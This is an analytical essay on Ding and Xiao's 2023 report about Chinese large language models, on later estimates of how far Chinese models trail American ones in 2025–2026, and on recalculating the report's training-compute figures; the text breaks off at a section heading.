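# Ding and Xiao's 2023 report on China's large language models, and how it compares with DeepSeek, Qwen and later models

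## The report and its authors' estimates of the gap in 2023

*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* is a report by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University and Jenny W. Xiao of Columbia University. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, published it in April 2023. It covers 26 AI models that Chinese laboratories released between 2020 and 2022. To Ding and Xiao's knowledge, nobody had yet studied such models in depth in English. They concluded that the best Chinese models' test results were "not far behind" the best Western ones. But two months later, Ding put the lag behind one American model at one and a half to two years, and he and Xiao wrote in an essay with Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that China trailed by years.

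### Language models, parameters and GPT-3

A language model is a program that predicts text. It takes a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. By adding a likely token and repeating the step, it writes. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given those before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

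Pre-training is the first, general stage of training a language model. Developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that turn an input into a prediction, so that its predictions better fit a large body of text. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. After pre-training, developers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on one narrow task.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters. It was a milestone because it could often handle a new task without fine-tuning, given only an instruction ("zero-shot") or a few worked examples in the prompt ("few-shot"). Several Chinese laboratories set out to build models to match it.

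Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a paper on one of the largest Chinese models of the time, estimates it for its own training method as eight times the number of tokens times the number of parameters. Doubling either the text or the model therefore doubles the compute. The usual unit is the petaFLOP/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days to train.

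That relation does not hold for a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only some of them on any given piece of text. Developers can therefore greatly increase the parameter count with little extra computation. Alibaba's M6-10T had ten trillion parameters, nearly sixty times as many as GPT-3, but by Ding and Xiao's figures its training took less than a fiftieth of GPT-3's compute.

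A benchmark, finally, is a fixed set of test tasks on which people compare models.

### How Ding and Xiao chose and studied the models

Ding and Xiao selected the large Chinese language and multimodal models they considered most significant, based on parameter count and training compute. (Multimodal models handle images, video or sound as well as text.) For each model they recorded who built and funded it, the data, the compute, the number of parameters, the benchmark scores, any discussion of ethics or governance, and the terms on which outsiders could use it. They read papers and announcements and interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories, including some who had worked on the models. They also followed discussion of the models on public WeChat accounts, on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and in the mainstream press. They ran no benchmarks of their own, so their account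 of performance relies on what the developers had published.

Despite the report's title, many of the 26 models in its sample are not language models. At least eleven work with images or video, including the picture generator CogView and the video generator CogVideo. ConSERT, a 345-million-parameter model for comparing sentences, is an odd fit for the selection rule because it needed only a few minutes of training on a single graphics chip. The report also uses "Chinese" loosely in some cases. NÜWA came from Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia and Peking University, and AR-LDM from Alibaba, the University of Waterloo and the Vector Institute, the last two of which are in Canada. These inclusions are tolerable in a survey of trends, but they mean the sample can't show what share of China's would-be rivals to GPT-3 had a given feature.

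Eighteen of the 26 models in the report's sample came out in 2021 and only seven in 2022. The last, an Arabic-language model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-sponsored laboratory, appeared on 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The sample therefore includes no models made in response to ChatGPT or to GPT-4, which came out a month before the report.

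### The argument from size

It is hard to compare a model that works in Chinese with one that works in English. One way Ding and Xiao dealt with this was to compare parameter counts. According to scaling laws, language models improve predictably as developers scale them up. If these laws hold, parameter counts can serve as a rough proxy for performance, and by this measure China had caught up quickly. Ding and Xiao wrote that within a year of GPT-3, Chinese developers had released even larger models, including Huawei's PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0, from the server maker Inspur.

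The dates in their own table bear out only half of that.

| Model | Developers | Released | Parameters | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 207 billion | 11 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 245 billion | 17 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | December 2021 | 260 billion | 19 |
| BaGuaLu | Tsinghua University, BAAI, Alibaba, Zhejiang Lab | April 2022 | 14.5 trillion (mixture of experts) | 23 |
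| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, BAAI, Zhipu AI | August 2022 | 130 billion | 27 |

Huawei and its partners published *PanGu-α* (2021) 11 months after GPT-3, while Yuan 1.0 came out after 17 months. The six-month difference is small, but not trivial when the dispute is over whether the lag is months or years.

A bigger problem with using size as a proxy is that, in Wu and colleagues' summary of the scaling laws, performance also improves with the amount of data and compute. The Chinese models had grown mainly in size. Wu and colleagues trained Yuan 1.0 on 180 billion tokens, or about three tokens for every four parameters. Huawei stopped training its largest PanGu-α after 40 billion, or about one for every five. Ding and Xiao kept their argument even though they knew the proxy had weakened. They noted that DeepMind's Chinchilla had shown in 2022 that more training data may matter as much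 as a larger model, and that the race for size then slowed.

Even among Chinese models of the period, size was a poor guide to performance. *ERNIE 3.0* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared Baidu's ten-billion-parameter model of the same name with earlier Chinese models on 19 Chinese-language datasets, without fine-tuning. The comparison included two smaller versions of Huawei's PanGu-α, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. The 13-billion version did worse than the 2.6-billion one on five of the 19 datasets, including news classification and one of the question-answering sets. ERNIE 3.0 beat the 13-billion version on 18. Baidu was testing its own product, so its margin over Huawei deserves some suspicion, but it had much less reason to favour one of Huawei's two models over the other.

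### The argument from benchmarks

Ding and Xiao's other evidence came from direct comparisons of Chinese and Western models on the same tests. Their strongest example is ERNIE 3.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of English tasks such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, picking the likelier cause of an event and working out what a pronoun refers to. On 3 July 2021 Sun and colleagues took first place with an English version of the model, which scored 90.6, against 90.4 for an American entry built on Google's T5 and 90.3 for Microsoft's DeBERTa. SuperGLUE's own server scores the entries, rather than the companies that submit them.

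Still, the lead was 0.2 points, and all three models were already above the human baseline of 89.8, so there was very little room left for a better model to score higher. Developers had also fine-tuned the leading models for the tasks. The win shows that Baidu could build an English model that matched the best at well-defined tasks, but it is weak evidence of the ability GPT-3 was famous for, which was doing tasks it hadn't been trained for.

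Yuan 1.0, by contrast, was the same kind of model as GPT-3, but Wu and colleagues tested it only in Chinese. They compared it with GPT-3 only on parameter count, training compute and training loss (a measure of a model's error in predicting its training text, where lower is better). Yuan's loss was 1.64 and GPT-3's was 1.73. These losses were measured on different texts in different languages, split into tokens in different ways, so Yuan's lower loss does not show that it was the better model.

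Ding and Xiao's table credits Yuan 1.0 with surpassing PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0, but the details weaken that claim. The scores that Wu and colleagues gave for PanGu-α on a Chinese reading-comprehension test, 1.46 for exact answers and 19.28 for partial overlap, match those that Sun and colleagues had published for its 13-billion-parameter version. Yuan 1.0, with 245 billion parameters, therefore appears to have beaten models of 13 billion and 10 billion. Even so, it gave fewer exact answers on that test than ERNIE 3.0, 5.58 against 7.61, although it was far ahead on partial overlap. The Yuan models that topped two public Chinese leaderboards were also 13-billion-parameter versions; Wu and colleagues thought fine-tuning the larger model uneconomical.

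Wu and colleagues also showed people 24 pieces written by Yuan 1.0, alongside human writing, and asked which was which. In 83 valid questionnaires, respondents were right 49 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. The pieces included couplets, poems and short dialogues, and the researchers admitted that the model began to repeat itself when asked for more than a thousand characters. They didn't test any other model with the same readers, so the result can't show a gap between models.

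The image models did somewhat better. Ding and Xiao reported that NÜWA, with only 870 million parameters, had the best results on eight tasks, including making pictures and videos from text and predicting how a video continues. CogView and Baidu's ERNIE-ViLG work from Chinese captions and OpenAI's DALL-E from English ones, so the Chinese developers translated the captions (Baidu with its own translation service) and reported better results than DALL-E's. Any translation errors should have lowered the Chinese models' scores, which makes these results a little more believable. But the developers chose the tests and reported the scores themselves, and they compared their models with the first DALL-E, whose successor OpenAI had announced a year before the report came out.

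Many of the remaining models were compared only with other Chinese models, on Chinese benchmarks such as CLUE and CUGE. Such results can only rank Chinese laboratories against one another.

This evidence suggests that by the end of 2021 Chinese laboratories could build models of GPT-3's size, and could match or beat Western models on particular tests of understanding and image generation. The published scores were not enough to determine whether any of their language models was as capable as GPT-3 overall.

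### WuDao 2.0

Ding and Xiao did not take Chinese claims at face value, most plainly in their treatment of WuDao 2.0. BAAI announced it in the summer of 2021 as a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. English-language coverage took it for the largest language model ever trained, and a writer in *Forbes* presented it as a symbol of "bigger, stronger, faster AI from China".

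Ding and Xiao found that no single model could do everything the press described, from writing text to folding proteins. WuDao 2.0 was a family of models that included the language model CPM-2; WenLan 2.0, which linked images and text; the picture generator CogView; and M6, a joint project of Alibaba and Tsinghua University. At the sizes in the report's table, these four models total a little over 300 billion parameters, most of them in mixtures of experts. No paper clearly described the publicized 1.75-trillion-parameter model. BAAI's developers claimed the best results on nine international benchmarks, but Ding and Xiao warned that the developers may have worded the prompts for some tests differently from OpenAI, which would make those scores not comparable with GPT-3's.

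This warning weakens the report's own argument from size. Ding and Xiao had cited BaGuaLu's 14.5 trillion parameters as a sign of China's standing, but if a count of 1.75 trillion could mean so little, that figure needed the same caution.

### What the authors said two months later

In June 2023 the magazine *Asterisk* published an interview with Ding, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*. His main complaint was that Western observers overrate China. He gave the example of WuDao 2.0, which he said nobody talked about any more and which had neither a paper nor a public interface. The report, however, listed a WuDao platform among the few Chinese products open to the public in January 2023. When the interviewer suggested that Chinese models were perhaps a year behind, Ding drew on the report to put the gap at about one and a half to two years, measured from GPT-3's release to the point where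 Chinese laboratories had alternatives that did as well on various benchmarks.

He thought the cause was partly how laboratories work. OpenAI and DeepMind could experiment without a commercial target, while researchers at Alibaba or Tencent had to meet performance indicators for making money. It made sense for them to commit people and time to a model like GPT-3 only once someone else had shown that the approach worked.

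Ding also described an advance that the report's measures could not capture. He argued that the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT came mainly from InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of training a model on human feedback, rather than from scale. People compare several of the model's answers to the same request and mark which are better. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the second one. This trains the language model to follow the user's request rather than merely continue text. Ding had seen nothing like it among the 26 models, nor any Chinese paper that used the technique on a large language model. He added that he might have missed something, since the report stopped at 2022, and that the published description of InstructGPT probably leaves out a good deal of practical know-how.

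The absence of human feedback from the papers is more informative than most of the benchmark scores, but a laboratory could have been working on it in late 2022 without having published anything.

Toner, Xiao and Ding's essay appeared in *Foreign Affairs* the same month. They were answering people such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had told the US Senate in May that regulation might slow American companies and let China move faster. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner's institute, CSET, summarizes their thesis that such worries are overblown because Chinese development lags and relies heavily on American research and technology. The three reported that Chinese researchers they had spoken with put their country's language models at least two or three years behind the American state of the art, and perhaps further. They pointed to Ernie Bot, Baidu's reply to ChatGPT,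 which the company had launched with only recorded demonstrations. They also no longer argued from model size, writing that more parameters do not make a better model, especially without more data and compute to match.

The two June estimates are more compatible than they seem. Ding measured how long Chinese developers took to match GPT-3. Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which used roughly as much compute as GPT-3, came out 17 and 19 months after it, close to the lower end of his range. The researchers in the essay were estimating how far China was behind the leading models, which kept improving. Two to three years before June 2023 was between mid-2020 and mid-2021, when everyone was copying GPT-3. Their estimate therefore implies that China had reached GPT-3's level but not got much further, while OpenAI had gone on to release ChatGPT and GPT-4. One would also expect this if nobody in China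 had yet mastered training on human feedback.

The phrase "not far behind" is harder to defend. It is reasonable for 2021, at least on some tests, but a reader would naturally take it to describe April 2023, and that conflicts with what Ding and Xiao wrote in June. Some of the change must come from the different purposes of the two pieces. The report was a survey meant partly to correct Western misconceptions about China, while the essay made an argument about American regulation that every Chinese weakness helped to support. But there was also new evidence, since ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Ernie Bot had all appeared after the report's sample closed. The essay's interviews could reveal things that benchmarks miss, because people inside a laboratory know about failures that never reach a paper. But readers could not tell how many researchers had given the estimate, or who they were.

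In November 2023, five months after the essay, L-Squared and Zhang tested its estimate of "years, not months" in *Putting China's Top LLMs to the Test*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. They complained that hardly anyone had examined the estimate by using the models. They gave three Chinese chatbots and GPT-4 two prompts for each of five kinds of office work: editing English, brainstorming, summarising, writing in Chinese and looking things up online. Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 did badly, and summarised a podcast mostly about development in Kenya as a comparison of North and South Tasmania. GPT-4 edited English better than Kimi, from the start-up Moonshot AI, and would discuss Taiwan, which Kimi refused to do. On the other tasks the two were hard to tell apart, and L-Squared and Zhang doubted that Chinese models were years behind.

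GPT-4 was then eight months old, so a model close to it would have been months behind. But L-Squared and Zhang called their method "far from rigorous" and said they would not be surprised if wider testing showed GPT-4's superiority more clearly. Ten everyday prompts are not a hard test for a strong model. An older American model such as GPT-3.5 might also have handled many of them, and because the test did not include one, it could not show how far behind Kimi was.

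## How far DeepSeek, Qwen and later Chinese models trail the United States

The gap between Chinese and American models has shrunk from years to months since 2023. Its exact size is still disputed, and two careful estimates for the same Chinese model can differ almost fourfold. By most 2026 measurements of general ability, the best released Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best released American ones. The gap was smaller on everyday coding and larger on research-level science and mathematics.

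### The models that changed the debate

The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Alibaba's Qwen3 followed in April 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November.

In April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek released V4 Pro. By the early summer GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI (now also called Z.ai), had topped a world ranking for agentic coding, in which a model completes a programming job over many steps. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as V4 Pro. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max is also from 2026. Chow (2026) wrote that July in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had seemingly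 cut the American lead from months to weeks. Chow's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, belongs to Alibaba. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came out in September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was out by late October.

### Gaps of a few percent

The best-known claim of near parity comes from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. The 2026 edition described the gap as "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The best American model led by 2.7 percent in March, and the two countries' models had traded places at the top several times since early 2025.

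That percentage is calculated from scores on Arena, a website where people send a request to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. The American model had 1,503 points and the Chinese one 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's score.

But the zero on this scale is arbitrary, so the percentage means nothing. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6 percent. If it took 1,000 away, the gap would rise to 8.4 percent, and nobody would have voted any differently. Only the difference in points carries information, and it converts into a chance of winning:

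P(American model preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

So people would choose the American model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons, leaving out ties. This small lead may understate the gap, because voters choose their own requests and many of these are probably too easy to reveal a difference between two strong models.

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, has also published percentages for the gap. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), it put the gap at 10 to 15 percent over the preceding year, 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. China Daily reported about 3 percent in October, after the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Neither article explains what these are percentages of. The downward trend is probably more informative than any single figure, provided that the analysts measured the gap the same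 way throughout.

*China Daily* is a state newspaper, but its article includes some doubts. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimated the gap at two to three months, whereas before DeepSeek's breakthrough it was two to three years. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, thought Chinese models were broadly comparable to American ones in basic abilities but weaker at difficult reasoning and using tools.

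### Turning scores into months

Measuring the gap in time avoids relying on a scale with an arbitrary zero. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. American laboratories built every frontier model during that period.

Epoch's yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method. Each model has an unknown capability, c. Each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a slope, s, which describes how sharply it separates models of similar ability. The expected score is then an S-shaped curve:

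expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the models' actual scores. It can therefore compare two models that were not tested on all the same benchmarks, as long as enough benchmarks overlap to link them. Ding and Xiao had no such method in 2023, when many Chinese models had scores only on Chinese benchmarks.

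The lag is the time between the release of an American model and the release of the first Chinese model to equal its ECI. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, is a good example because several Chinese models came close to it. Epoch later re-estimated the scores as it added more results.

| Model | Released | Earlier ECI estimate (range) | Later ECI estimate (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
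| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 146.76 (144.48–148.80) | 147.27 (144.19–154.26) |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 145.26 (141.93–148.42) | 145.81 (142.32–152.99) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 145.05 (142.80–146.99) | 145.60 (142.44–152.09) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 144.60 (140.97–147.18) | 146.46 (143.27–152.46) |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | – | 148.22 (145.05–154.59) |

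On the central estimates, no Chinese model had matched o3 by the end of 2025, so the lag was more than eight months and still growing. But the range for Alibaba's July model reached 148.42, well above o3's central score. If the model's true capability was near the top of that range, Alibaba had caught up in a little over three months. The overlap between the two models' ranges doesn't show that they were equal, but it leaves unclear whether the lag was about three months or more than eight.

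In the later estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed o3 by 0.8 points instead of 2.2, although neither model had changed. By the same estimates, Chinese developers took nine months to catch up with o3, which Kimi K2.5 passed on 27 January 2026. In 2023 Ding had made the same calculation for GPT-3 and got one and a half to two years, so by this one comparison the lag had roughly halved.

On scaling01's trendline, OpenAI's models gained about 14 ECI points a year, so an error of three points in a model's score shifts its estimated lag by two and a half months. Epoch's seven-month average is therefore more reliable than any one of the dates used to calculate it.

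Epoch AI has published a shorter lag for 2026, though it compares open-weight models with closed ones. Since January, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. GPT-5.5 also leads GPT-5 by 8 points, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The same gap in points can correspond to different lengths of time because progress comes in jumps, from several companies, rather than steadily.

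### One model, several lags

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails vary even more. DeepSeek's own report on the model put it three to six months behind the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in April 2026 on its own suite of benchmarks, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts it about eight months behind the best publicly released American models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* notes that CAISI still considered it the most capable Chinese model it had assessed. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb estimated a lag of 2.2 months by finding the earliest closed model with the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

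Some of these testers have a stake in the results. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, describes the centre's work as part of advancing American leadership in AI. DeepSeek had good reason to present its model favourably, so its admission of a lag is good evidence that the lag existed, and suggests that 2.2 months is too low an estimate for general ability.

Estimates of Kimi K3's lag were similarly split. The blogger scaling01 compared K3 with the nearest American models above and below it, and estimated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index. On a preliminary ECI score, K3 fell between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 attributes the difference to the fact that agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, so it measured everyday usefulness more than general capability.

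Moonshot's own results had the same slant. The company published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agentic work, none tested long documents or cybersecurity, and the set included little serious mathematics. When Epoch ran FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

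The gap was widest in hacking. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 within days of its announcement, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. That same week, analysts were talking of a gap of "weeks", according to Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026). Both could be right for the tests they relied on, because K3 is level with the leaders at some kinds of programming but far behind them at breaking into computers, and a single lag in months averages over that difference.

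### Public and private tests

A more damaging objection is that Chinese developers tune their models to public benchmarks, so their scores overstate what the models can do. The history of the Artificial Analysis index seems at first to support this. In January 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-4.7, was nine points behind the leader, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI news item. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the gap at six points in April. It later shrank to three.

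On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index, with 60 percent of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. The gap grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best models that anyone could download scored only 32. One of these was an updated version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The model's September release had reduced the gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence to about 3 percent, but on the new index the updated version was 45 percent below the leader.

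Yang (2026), in the Chinese news report *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, took the jump as a sign that the private questions had removed inflated scores from the index. That is probably part of the explanation, but Artificial Analysis also changed what the index tests. It dropped three tests and added harder ones, including 70 scientific research tasks on which K3.1 Pro scored 34 percent and the leader 63 percent. Harder tests widen the gaps between models that had similar scores near the top, whether or not anyone had tuned those models for the tests.

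Other details also suggest that test secrecy isn't the whole explanation. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already given more weight to private tests in September "to prevent gaming", and the gap in the next version, 4.3, was still only three points. FrontierCode 2.0, which grades code on whether a project's maintainer would accept it, is entirely private. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent on it, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7 percent, though far below Opus 5.5 at 46 percent. One of the widest gaps, 37 percent against 68, came on a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, a test whose questions have mostly been public since 2025, so tuning to public questions should have helped the Chinese model.

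The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school contest, is a more direct check because its questions are new every year. Models trained before the 2025 paper could have been trained on the 2024 questions but not the 2025 ones. From 2024 to 2025, the scores of seven Chinese models fell by an average of 21 percent and those of 12 Western models by 10 percent, although human contestants found the 2025 paper no harder. A larger drop would be expected if the Chinese models had relied more on familiar questions. But the difference could be chance (p = 0.09), some of the models were trained late enough to have seen both papers, and two other groups of testers, using different models, found a much smaller difference or almost none. Results also varied widely between laboratories. The score of Alibaba's Qwen3 fell by only 2 percent, while that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell by 21 percent.

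The evidence makes some tuning to public benchmarks likely, but it doesn't show that Chinese models' scores generally overstate their ability. A better test would give the same models public and private questions of equal difficulty.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, offer a way to reconcile the shrinking gap with the sudden jump. They argue that every benchmark belongs to an era. A leading laboratory finds a new method and pulls ahead, others work out the method, copy it and catch up on that era's benchmarks, and then the cycle repeats. They distinguish eras of early scaling, reasoning and agentic models, and find that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. However, they compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, and the first open model in their comparison is Meta's Llama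 2. They also measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. The leader usually has a better model by then, so catching up faster does not necessarily mean a smaller lag behind the best model available.

### Models that nobody outside can use

Nearly all these estimates compare released models. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Zhipu's Tang Jie warned that the gap might be widening, even though recent open-source releases suggested the opposite. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* also quotes Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen series, who gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought they could realistically catch up in that time.

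Tang could be right about a widening gap if American companies restrict access to their best models, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. scaling01 estimated the model's ECI at 161, well above the 155.5 of Kimi K3, which came out three months later.

The effect of Mythos Preview on the estimated lag depends on how the lag is measured. If it is the time since American models first reached the level of the best Chinese model, K3, it stays at about five months, because K3 was far below Mythos Preview. If it is the time China will need to reach the present American frontier, Mythos Preview counts. On scaling01's trendline, Chinese models match it in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. This forecast assumes that the trend holds.

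The estimated lag also depends on whether models are dated from internal use, announcement or release. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before the April announcement. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it, and counting from the announcement, Kimi K2.5 took 13 months to catch up rather than nine. However, the released version of o3 may have differed slightly from the announced one, and Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models. The extra lead from unreleased models can also be short-lived. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, whose ECI of 160 was almost the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview.

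By late November 2026, forecasts had become less favorable to China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could trail US models by up to nine months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expected to need 12 months or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power.

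## Computing power and dependence on American technology

Ding and Xiao found signs that some Chinese laboratories were short of computing power as early as 2021, before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Several compute figures in their report are wrong, some by a wide margin, but most of their conclusions still hold after correction. Chinese developers have since come within months of the best American models, often with a fraction of the training compute. This is partly due to better engineering and partly due to the use of American chips and American models' answers, though people disagree about how much each contributed.

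### Checking the compute figures

Ding and Xiao wrote that some Chinese models matched or surpassed GPT-3 in training compute. They put Yuan 1.0 at 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days and ERNIE 3.0 Titan at about 3,634, compared with 3,650 for GPT-3. They thought other models performed worse because their developers lacked compute. Huawei stopped training PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens, or 796 petaFLOP/s-days. Alibaba trained its language model PLUG for 35 days instead of the planned 120, using about 427 petaFLOP/s-days. Ding and Xiao also found that most developers depended on Nvidia's chips.

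One way to check such figures is to estimate the number of operations used in training. Training a model without experts takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The hardware gives an independent estimate:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × fraction of peak achieved × training time

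Ding and Xiao's figure for GPT-3's training compute is right. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,646 petaFLOP/s-days.

Their figure for Yuan 1.0 is not quite comparable with GPT-3's. Wu and colleagues used a factor of eight instead of six because their chips discarded intermediate results to save memory and recalculated them later. This recalculation takes computing time but does not improve the model, and GPT-3's figure excludes it. With a factor of six, the figure for Yuan 1.0 is about 3,070 petaFLOP/s-days, 16 percent less than GPT-3's.

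The figure for ERNIE 3.0 Titan is actually an estimate for a model like GPT-3. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, estimated that 2,048 Nvidia V100 chips would need 28 days to train such a model. Their total of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP is exactly 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days, so Ding and Xiao seem to have compared GPT-3 with itself. Baidu was still training Titan when their paper appeared. Ding and Xiao's own table puts Titan at 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, less than a seventh of GPT-3's compute, which would correspond to training on about 27 billion tokens. That is believable for an unfinished model, so Titan can no longer be counted as having used roughly as much compute as GPT-3.

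Ding and Xiao's table lists "96 Nvidia A100 GPUs" for GLM-130B, but Zeng, Liu and colleagues' *GLM-130B* (2022) describes 96 servers with eight A100s each, or 768 chips. Training the model on 400 billion tokens took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, almost the same as GPT-3. The table gives 4.6 × 10²². An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, and 96 of them running at 30 percent of that speed for 60 days would do 4.7 × 10²², very close to the table's figure. The same 30 percent assumption reproduces the table's figures for four other models trained on A100s, so Ding and Xiao probably calculated GLM-130B's figure this way, counting servers as chips.

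The table's operation count for Taiyi, a Chinese version of the picture generator Stable Diffusion, is impossible. Taiyi's 32 A100s could have done at most 3.6 × 10²¹ operations in 100 hours, and the table gives seven times as many, which fits 100 days. The largest error is in the entry for ERNIE 3.0, the ten-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained on 375 billion tokens.

| Model | Ding and Xiao's table (FLOP) | Recalculated (FLOP) | Likely reason for the difference |
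|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | 5.8 × 10²² | 5.0 × 10²² | Different counting method |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 × 10²² | Unclear; over 9,000 times too low |
| Yuan 1.0 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²³ (3.5 × 10²³ with repeated steps) | Wrong conversion from petaFLOP/s-days |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 4.2 × 10²² | Unknown | The report's text uses GPT-3's figure |
| GLM-130B | 4.6 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²³ | Servers counted as chips |
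| Taiyi | 2.6 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²¹ | Hours counted as days |

Chinese laboratories matched GPT-3's training compute but, on these figures, did not surpass it. GLM-130B's test results are consistent with that. Zeng and colleagues reported that it beat GPT-3 by 0.9 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and by 5 percent at predicting the last word of a passage. Although they were testing their own model, their English tests are harder to dismiss than the Chinese ones used for Yuan 1.0.

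The corrections also change the trend. China's largest training runs stayed at about GPT-3's level between Yuan 1.0 in October 2021 and GLM-130B in August 2022, whereas the table shows them shrinking to about a ninth of their former size. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 67 times as much as GLM-130B. By the time the report appeared, "not far behind" was a poor description of China's position on compute.

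### Shortages before the export controls

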